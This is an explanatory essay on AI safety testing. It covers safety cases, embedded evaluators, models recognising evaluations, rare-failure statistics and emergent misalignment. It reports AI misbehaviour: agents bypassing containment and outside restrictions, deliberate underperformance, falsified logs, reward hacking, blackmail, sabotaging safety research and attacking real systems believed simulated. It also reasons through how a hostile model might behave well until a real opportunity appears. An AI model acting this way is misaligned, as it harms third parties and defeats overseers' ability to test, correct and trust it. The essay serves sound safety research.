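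In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

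A safety case would have to explain why results from one model apply to the next. Apollo 4's engineers could use their ablation program to extend the flight's results to conditions it had not reached. OpenAI has no comparably tested way to calculate how a model will behave after more training, so its safety cases will probably need to rely more on containment.

### Whether OpenAI tried the containment on weaker models

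In August, OpenAI held back its largest run while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the models' behaviour and validate the safeguards. This was close to a trial at lower stakes, but "smaller-scale" may refer to the size of the run rather than the model's ability. The accounts of the changes after September describe attacks by OpenAI's strongest models and mention no earlier trial with weaker ones.

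Starting with weaker models would have shown little about the barriers. OpenAI's earlier models had given up at restrictions that the long-running model later got past, so if the barriers had held against them, that would have reflected the models' lack of persistence. Testing a barrier requires an attacker at least as capable as the model it will hold. This makes the test dangerous, because a successful attacker may get out. Engineers can reduce the danger by putting a second barrier around the one they are testing, so OpenAI's several independent layers are also valuable during the tests.

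Engineers could, however, test the shutdown mechanism with a weak model, or even a simple program that deliberately makes a forbidden connection, and see whether the job stops. Such a test might have exposed September's shutdown failure at almost no risk. Low-stakes trials are most useful here for parts whose performance does not depend on the model's capability.

### The outside assessors

Outside testers have traditionally examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation unconnected to NASA's programme, wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), its paper on the subject, argues that pre-release testing could not have caught the July incident, which happened much earlier in development.

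On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at training, evaluations and staff use, within agreed limits, and may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of their work.

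The nonprofit research lab Transluce has published more detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. They can use a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff. They can also read the models' unedited reasoning, safety case documents, and many records of past training and test runs. OpenAI approves the staff members and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce accepts no payment and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

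Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recounts that Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and that Sam Altman responded in September with the same promise for OpenAI. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

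Giving an assessor even limited access to test results is better than letting only the developer see them. A developer can delay reporting bad news even when the harm falls on outsiders. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government statistics site in June, and that the authorities were not told until September. An assessor who had seen the records could have pressed for earlier disclosure.

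However, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, such as the model mainly responsible for the July break-in, a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. If a similar model misbehaved during the pilot, Transluce could give its full findings to the board's safety committee but could not publish them.

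## Whether a model behaves the same when the stakes are real

A heat shield chars the same way with or without a crew behind it, but an AI model responds to text, and the text in a trial usually differs from the text in real use. An exam-style question, an invented company or a password left in plain view can all be signs of a test. If the model responds to these signs, its behaviour in the trial may be a poor guide to its behaviour in real use.

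Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. A model may behave more carefully in tests because training rewarded careful behaviour more consistently in text that looks like a test, without any plan to deceive anyone. More tests of the same kind would keep giving the same reassuring result, as tests of Apollo 6's fuel lines did when frost protected the lines. A model might also behave well in trials because it has aims its developers would reject and is waiting for a chance to act on them. Researchers have experimental evidence that models recognise tests and sometimes act differently. The case for deliberate waiting is mostly theoretical, and its best-known version concerns far higher stakes than a company's ordinary mistakes.

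### The first attempt that counts

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an AI much more capable than people, built with anything like today's methods, would kill everyone.

Part of their argument is about testing. Because developers train a model instead of designing its aims, those aims may only roughly match what they wanted. Developers can study, correct and switch off an AI while it is too weak to overpower them, but not once it is strong enough to win. All their evidence comes from the earlier period, but their safety measures have to work in the later one, when a hostile act would succeed. If the measures failed then, nobody would be able to try again.

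Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but they cannot reach it to replace a valve after launch. For example, NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that propellant had seeped past valves during the eleven-month cruise and reacted in the pipes when the system was pressurised. Much of the design came from Earth-orbiting satellites, which do not coast for eleven months before firing their main engines.

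The comparison supports the claim that competent engineers can miss a fault that appears only under mission conditions, but it is weaker support for the claim that they get only one attempt. After losing Mars Observer, NASA flew copies of several of its instruments on a probe that reached Mars in 1997. Space agencies have learned a great deal from lost probes because losing one leaves the agency intact. The AI argument therefore depends on a failure being impossible to recover from, which the history of space probes cannot establish.

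### The case for learning from smaller failures

OpenAI has defended the opposite approach, which it calls iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company said it had once expected human-level AI to arrive in a single dramatic moment, but now expected a series of increasingly useful systems. It thought the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. The July 2026 break-in fits this description, since it did limited damage and led to better monitoring and containment.

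In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explained more exactly when this works. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters very much. A developer can then keep scoring the model's decisions and retraining it, so that bad decisions become rarer and little harm accumulates. If a model makes 1,000 decisions before anyone corrects it, and none can cost more than $10, the loss is at most $10,000. The developer needs a good way to score decisions, but does not need to prove in advance that the model will handle every new situation well.

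In dividing the alignment problem into parts, Christiano set aside cases where one decision could do irreversible harm. His argument supports using a model where mistakes do little harm, but it does not show that a model that has done well there is ready for work where mistakes could do serious harm.

Reviewers of the book have questioned other steps in its argument. A review in Lawfare calls the central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. On the third question, a commenter on *The problem*, MIRI's own statement of its case, estimates that takeover would be about a third as likely if people first had three years to work with near-human AI. That is a personal estimate, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on what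 happens before superhuman AI exists.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that no trial could count against the theory that an AI is hostile if we would expect both a safe AI and a patient hostile one to behave well today.

The step about changed conditions is the hardest to deny. Developers who deploy gradually can keep each model only slightly more capable than the last, but they cannot harmlessly test an AI by giving it a real opportunity to overpower them. They can only simulate such an opportunity, and the model may recognise the simulation.

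Developers may still learn something from earlier good behaviour. They would learn almost nothing only if hostile models held back at every earlier stage, including weaker models that are worse at judging their chances of success. Some would probably act too soon and reveal their aims. Gradual deployment could therefore expose bad aims if models develop them before they become good at recognising tests. Otherwise, developers may miss the warning.

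This also partly answers Barnett and colleagues. Nobody can safely test the whole prediction, but researchers can measure whether models recognise tests, whether they then act differently, and whether they hide it.

### How well models recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from a test or from real use. A model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a simple human baseline scored 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents, which carry out tasks with tools, than on ordinary chats.

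A later study found more striking results, although it used a different measure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked it to classify them. They also searched the model's original reasoning for signs that it had considered the same question unprompted.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers graders or oversight |
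|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other aims) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well by an unintended shortcut) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME, a mathematics test | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The model could identify nearly every test when asked, but it mentioned an alignment test in only about a quarter of the scheming transcripts. It may often not have considered whether it was being tested while it worked, or it may have done so without writing it down. The ability may also be fairly shallow. Williams and colleagues found that the classifications relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style wording or a request to create a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests, users seem to have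 been trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model can also identify the specific test it is taking. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases where the model did this on BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web, and then decrypted the answers. The model's manners didn't change, but the measurement was ruined because the model had stopped doing the research that the test was supposed to measure.

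In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI traced where this kind of reasoning came from in its o3 model. One stage of training was meant only to improve the model's abilities and included no alignment tests. Over that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. A model that gets better at working out what earns a reward may also get better at noticing who is checking. This weakens the hope that developers will see hidden aims before models learn to recognise a test, because ordinary training seems to be enough to teach them to do so.

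### When recognition changes the result

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published an experiment that trained models not to act covertly, for example by withholding or distorting important information. They taught o3 and a smaller model to reason through written rules against such behaviour before acting. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent.

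The models often remarked that they were in an alignment test, so the tests may not be a fair sample of their behaviour. When the researchers altered the written reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the model believed it was in a test and more common if it believed it was not. Part of the roughly thirtyfold improvement may therefore come from the models recognising the test, and the experiment could not show how much would last in real use.

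OpenAI later found the same ambiguity at a different stage of o3's training. In one test, an agent has recorded values above a permitted limit and is under pressure to falsify the log. Between the end of o3's abilities training and its release, its rate of misbehaviour on this test fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent, while the share of responses with reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing about graders.

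Recognising a test does not always make a model look safer. In one test, the model learned that a high score would stop its developers from deploying it. The rate of reasoning about oversight rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent, and the rate of misbehaviour, which here meant deliberately doing badly, rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

Anthropic has sometimes withheld a test's full results because it judged that the test was too obvious to the model. Willison (2025) quotes the company's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, which describes testing the model in extreme scenarios designed to provoke blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a financial crime. The model gave many signs that it recognised these as tests. The scenarios were many variations on only three stories, so Anthropic suspected that the model recognised them even when it did not say so, and did not publish the full results.

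*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment from November 2026 that gave a model a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut built into it. The only thing that varied was a line, sometimes added at the start, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
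|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Only the line differs, so the comparison is clean, but peralice calls the work very tentative and chose this change because it had seemed the most revealing. The line may also have worked as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome. If so, part of the difference is that the newer model was better at responding to hints.

The rest of peralice's results make that explanation look incomplete. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of attempts across a set of honeypots, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have an exploitable flaw. After looking more closely, peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 lied, overclaimed and exploited weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 did. A developer who relied on the honeypots could have wrongly concluded that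 the newer model was much more honest.

### Suppressing recognition inside the model

Researchers can try to remove the recognition and see what the model does without it. They record the model's internal state, the long list of numbers it calculates while reading, on text that resembles a test and on similar text that does not. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with recognising tests:

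v = average state on test-like text − average state on realistic text

Researchers then subtract some multiple of v from the model's state while it works. If the model behaves worse, recognising the test may have been suppressing the bad behaviour.

Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, the model it restricted in April 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the results, suppressing these directions made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The limited effects are modest evidence against the idea that the model was concealing those last three behaviours during tests, which are the ones that matter most to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

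The increase in cooperation with misuse is harder to interpret, because text that resembles a safety test often also resembles a malicious request. Subtracting v could therefore make the model worse at noticing malice, and it would then refuse less often even if recognising tests had never affected its behaviour. Across six versions of the experiment, those with more evaluation awareness generally also had more misaligned behaviour, which is the opposite of what we would expect if recognising a test simply made the model behave better. Six versions are too few for a firm conclusion, and directly changing a model's internal state may have side effects.

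Anthropic also uses tools that translate a model's internal state into words. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes applying one to transcripts that the company's monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. In some, the model internally treated the situation as a test without saying so, and behaved well. In others, it treated the environment as fake, apparently recognised that the test was about whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. Anthropic did not consider any of these patterns a sign of serious misalignment, but they show that recognising a test can change behaviour in either direction.

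For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal state could largely distinguish tests from real use, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. The figures for the newest model are higher. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of audit transcripts in which a judging model concluded that recognition had shaped a real choice:

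| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema's complaint is that Anthropic does not report which way those choices went or how large the effect was. This matters a great deal to anyone deciding how far to trust the audit. If recognition made the model more careful in most of the 43 percent, the audit overstates its safety. If the model misbehaved because it thought nothing was real, the audit understates it. Anthropic could publish the results of the same scenarios with recognition suppressed, which would give outsiders at least a rough size for the effect.

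### Real consequences that looked like a test

Treating the real world as a test can be more immediately dangerous. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The outside partner that built the tests told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

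Anthropic had found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a batch that contained the fourth case, from January 2026. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious.

These trials were designed to be low-stakes. The models had been told they were attacking practice targets, and the stakes were real only because somebody made a mistake. Such a mistake can do much more harm if a model behaves worse when it believes nothing is real. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both its own security practices and two faults in the models. The models were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and they were prone to motivated reasoning, which means reaching whatever conclusion suits the task. For example, a model may convince itself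 that a target is simulated because it would otherwise have to stop.

Anthropic has since added scenarios that measure how readily a model takes seriously harmful actions after deciding that its situation is not real. It found that Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were significantly less likely to take such actions than Mythos 5. In guidance quoted by cheema, Anthropic allows Claude to point out that it may be in a test but asks it "to behave as if the consequences may be real". If training could reliably produce this behaviour, it would matter much less whether a model recognised a test, because it would still act as it does when the stakes are real.

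Training a model not to recognise tests is riskier. OpenAI warns that penalising reasoning about being tested, or the internal signs of it, might only teach the model to avoid detection. The company is using the reasoning that models still write down to check other ways of detecting when a model recognises a test.

### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can also make tests harder to distinguish from real use. OpenAI simulates deployment by replaying real users' recent conversations and having a new model write the last response. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12 percent of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.38 percent for real ones.

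The company can also check the method's predictions after release. Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates. They had updated the method after the model's release, so the forecasts were not strictly made in advance. They also applied the method to earlier models in hindsight.

Where the rate of a behaviour had changed by at least half since the previous model, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall, since the simulation was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 behaviours. The simulation was mainly better at predicting large changes, which are what a developer most needs to know about before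 a release.

The worst error concerned what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting it as a web search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attributed most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real systems, and less to changes in what users asked. The same method would have revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, an earlier model, before its release.

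Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files, websites and other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the systems' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then asked a judging model to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. With a basic simulator, the judging model chose the simulated session by mistake 11.6 percent of the time. After they gave the simulator the original code, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services, that rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

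Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were typically wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent private data.

These tests greatly reduce the problem of models recognising artificial prompts, but they are much less useful for testing how a model behaves when the stakes are high. They replay people's past conversations, which contain few opportunities to do great harm and took place with an older and usually weaker model. If a model behaved differently only when it had an exceptional opportunity, these replays would seldom include one. Testers can add such opportunities by hand, but models recognise those scenarios as artificial most easily.

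### What deliberate waiting would require

The experiments show that current models can identify most conventional tests and that this recognition changes the results of some of them. They do not show that any model has behaved well in order to get a chance to do harm later. To do that, a model would need to have an aim that survived further training, recognise a real opportunity, and keep its intentions out of anything its developers read.

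There is some evidence that models have the abilities they would need to behave differently when the stakes are real. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks without detection, which the company considers weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. There is very little evidence that models aim to behave differently. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of models, it found models working around restrictions to finish a user's task, but no long-term strategic deception. OpenAI found reasoning about oversight in about 0.03 percent of a sample of ChatGPT responses, and the model did not show in any of the confirmed cases that it knew it was in real use.

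A patient, hostile model would also leave no such evidence, so these findings cannot rule one out. But waiting for a real opportunity is hard if the model sometimes mistakes a test for one. *Deployment Awareness* argues that recognising most tests is therefore less dangerous than it seems. Suppose a hostile model takes 1,000 tests and recognises 99 percent of them. It would mistake the other ten for real opportunities. If it had a 50 percent chance of misbehaving each time, its chance of getting through all ten without misbehaving would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

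A more cautious model could hold back whenever it had any doubt, which would make it much harder to catch. It would also pass up most of its real opportunities, since a striking chance to seize control is what a tester would invent. Developers benefit from that caution as long as the model cannot be sure whether it is being tested. Conventional tests seem to create little doubt, however. When asked, GPT-5.2 mistook only about one in 10,000 of the scheming transcripts for real use. A hostile model with the same ability would make an average of one mistake in 10,000 such tests, rather than ten in 1,000.

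Developers therefore need reasons for confidence that do not depend on fooling the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment across all situations is very unlikely in the company's current models. For misalignment that appears only in certain situations, it also relies on monitoring, isolation and other measures to limit the harm. Among other limitations of this argument, the company notes that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models become larger.

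## How far a clean test result can be extended

A model that behaves the same way in tests and in real use can still pass a trial and fail later, because the trial covers only a sample of what people will ask of it. NASA had only a couple of fast uncrewed flights, but its engineers could predict far more about the next entry than two successes alone would support. AI developers can run millions of trials, but they find it harder than NASA did to explain why the results should apply outside those trials.

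### What a run without failures can prove

Suppose a system has the same chance p of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A common way to put an upper limit on p is to find the value at which such a lucky run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

upper limit on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n.

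| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million |

The heat shields of Apollo 4 and Apollo 6 both survived. Without other evidence, two successes in two flights are consistent with a failure rate of up to 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Only Apollo 4 reached lunar-return speed, and one success is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95 percent. NASA would have needed about 300 flights without a failure to lower that limit to 1 percent.

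NASA's confidence in the heat shield came from physics rather than a count of successful flights. Its engineers could calculate much of how heat moves through the shield's Avcoat, and the char and temperatures on Apollo 4 showed how much margin remained.

A million clean test conversations with an AI model give an upper limit of 3 failures per million. A service that handles a billion conversations a day could then have up to 3,000 failures a day. That may be tolerable if a failure is a clumsy answer, but not if it is a usable recipe for a weapon. OpenAI gives an example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A test of a million conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of including one, yet at a billion conversations a day the failure would happen about 100 times daily.

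The conversations must also be independent, and they often aren't. Suppose 10,000 people supplied 100 conversations each, and whether the model failed depended entirely on the person. The trial would then amount to 10,000 tests, and the upper limit would be 3 people in 10,000.

A clean result also means little if the test would not have revealed a failure. OpenAI's live trial of GPT-4o, for example, measured whether users liked the model's responses but not whether those responses were flattering. The failure rate may be higher in real use than in the trial if the model detected the test and behaved differently, or if attackers have since found better methods.

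### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Developers can learn more from each trial by measuring how close it came to failing, as NASA did when it measured the depth of the char. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. The researchers call the chance that a particular request produces a particular behaviour the request's elicitation probability. In most of their experiments, they could calculate the probability that the model would write one specific harmful sentence, so they did not have to wait for a bad answer.

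Much of the danger in a large release comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. The method forecasts how high these will go as the number of requests grows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every request in a small test set.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one find the share of requests, 1/n, that score at least as high.
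4. Fit a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b, through these points.
5. Extend the line to a much rarer request, such as the top one in 100,000, and convert its score back into a probability.

The statistics of extreme values gives reasons to expect a straight line at the high end, but does not guarantee one.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on computer-written requests for help with making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a range of test and deployment sizes, 72 percent of forecasts of the single most dangerous request were within a factor of ten. These forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method.

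This is accurate enough to warn a developer that a failure is likely to appear after release, but it is less useful for certifying that a failure rate is acceptable, because a tenfold error could mean 3,000 failures a day instead of 300.

The researchers tested forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test set. A service that ran a trial of a million conversations and then handled a billion a day would reach that ratio on its first day. The researchers drew the test and deployment requests from the same source and did not study attackers who adapt. Their method extends a result only to more requests of the same kind, whereas NASA could use its ablation program to extend Apollo 4's result to harsher entries.

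Testing each request once can be very misleading. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. Over 10,000 attempts at each request, it complied at least once with 74 percent. The models' safety ranking also changed as the number of attempts grew.

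Sampling ten thousand answers per request takes a lot of computation, so the researchers made harmful answers more common. They altered the model's internal calculations to create an unsafe version and sampled answers from that. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model, divided by its probability under the unsafe one. On average, this weighting corrects for the alteration. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models.

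### Conditions that a trial leaves out

Angell and colleagues also reworded the harmful requests without trying to disguise them. For one demeaning question, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Anyone who tested only the first wording could have concluded that the model would almost never answer.

Atmospheric entries are much easier to survey. A few measured quantities define an entry, mainly the speed, the angle and the capsule's weight and lift, and nearby values usually produce similar heating. Engineers could therefore calculate that Apollo 4 had reached 93 percent of the maximum design heat load but only 62 percent of the maximum design heating rate. But Orion's shield cracked during a lull in the heating, which its engineers had not treated as a separate danger. Once they had identified the lull, they could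 measure and reproduce it.

There is no agreed set of quantities that defines the uses of a language model, so nobody can calculate what percentage of those uses a trial has covered. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, point out that a failure probability depends on both the model and the mix of prompts. They used a second model to generate prompts from random numbers, then estimated how often the model under test would give extremely long or repetitive answers. Changing the second model changed the mix of prompts, and the estimates varied substantially. They warn against treating such estimates as failure rates in real use.

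OpenAI's method replays real conversations, so testers don't have to invent the mix. Williams and colleagues argue that this largely reduces coverage to two more manageable problems, replaying enough conversations and spotting misbehaviour in them. Their evidence on ordinary chat is encouraging. They estimate that with a perfect copy of OpenAI's live systems, the largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. But the forecasts left out business accounts, the coding tool Codex, other companies' software built on the models, and any conversation with an attached file, so their accuracy is weak evidence about how well anyone could forecast the way agents behave.

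### Safety training that worked only in chat

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a case in which safety training appeared to succeed because of which situations they tested. They had trained models on coding tasks with flaws that allowed reward hacking. The models learned to exploit the flaws and then began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging safety research.

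The researchers then gave the models standard safety training with chat-like prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that this training reduced the misbehaviour to zero in chat-like tests, so a trial limited to chat would have looked like a complete success. In some tests of agents, however, up to 70 percent of the misbehaviour remained.

The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, in which researchers tell the model, while it is learning the shortcuts, that reward hacking is acceptable in the task at hand. The model still learns to do it, but MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this instruction reduced misbehaviour elsewhere by 75 to 90 percent. Their explanation is that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission weakens the association.

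In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both the problem and the remedy. They gave Llama-3.3-70B 103 coding problems whose tests contained deliberate errors, which gave it a strong incentive to cheat. Wider misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, but versions trained with inoculation prompts scored about the same for misbehaviour as versions that never learned to cheat. However, they note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested. Whether the remedy works may therefore depend on the model or the training setup.

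Anthropic had found a similar gap in models it had released. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios where they worked as agents. It concluded that the main cause was safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat without tool use.

The researchers first tried to fix this by training a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in scenarios much like the tests. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice, reduced the rate as much and did better on a broader assessment.

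Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios close to a test can lower the test score without making the model much safer elsewhere. The test also becomes less useful to the developer. NASA could use the same arc jet to improve a material and to check it without this problem, because Avcoat does not learn to recognise the test. In later work, after substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic explored a wider range of simulated deployments and still found concerning behaviour.

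### When a narrow change spreads

Training can also change behaviour that nobody meant to affect. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. According to Dubiński and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original study, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, and 65 percent of the time when the questions resembled the coding tasks.

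The implied intention seemed to matter more than the code itself. When users in the training examples requested insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, the same code did not appear to cause broad misalignment.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical and financial advice and with dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that a model learns about many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, and that narrow training on bad behaviour strengthens the villainous ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four models and found internal features related to deception and manipulation that became stronger during the training. Adjusting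 a single feature could make a normal model misaligned in up to 62 percent of its answers, or return a misaligned model almost to normal.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rejects the idea that a model given harmful training takes on an evil character. The researchers used the model's internal calculations before that training to measure how similar each of 822 test prompts was to the training data. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers afterwards, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Rewriting the training data in a different format while keeping its content cut the effect by about half on average.

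Both explanations could be partly right. Features associated with villains may drive the behaviour, while similarity to the training data determines which prompts trigger it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal state before the training could help predict which questions would go badly.

If such predictions became reliable, developers could calculate where a change would have side effects, using something like NASA's ablation program. The predictions are not yet reliable. Li and colleagues' correlation is between averages for groups of up to 20 prompts, which hides much of the variation between single prompts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect itself is sensitive to minor details. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of the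 apparent improvement came from a difference in the length of the training answers.

### Faults that hide behind a cue

Dubiński and colleagues found that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment from ordinary tests. They mixed harmful training examples with good ones, or gave the harmful examples an innocent explanation, then questioned the models with and without a reminder of the training.

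| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With a reminder of the training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% helpful chat | Under 0.4% | 25.0%, when asked to answer in a code template |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% normal recipes | 0%, to a remark about being bored on a road trip | 8.7%, to the same remark about a fishing trip |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1%, when the question mentioned a class |

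A tester who did not know about the recipes would have had little reason to ask about fishing. Further training on good behaviour worked much better than mixing. After training on 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41 percent of the time, even with the code template.

Inoculation prompting also left hidden faults. Some models trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt later misbehaved when the system prompt merely told them to be direct and honest. This is weaker evidence against Anthropic's use of the method, because the experiments were small and the models copied prepared answers. The hidden misbehaviour usually decreased when models learned from their own answers or from examples that included reasoning, as they do in Anthropic's training.

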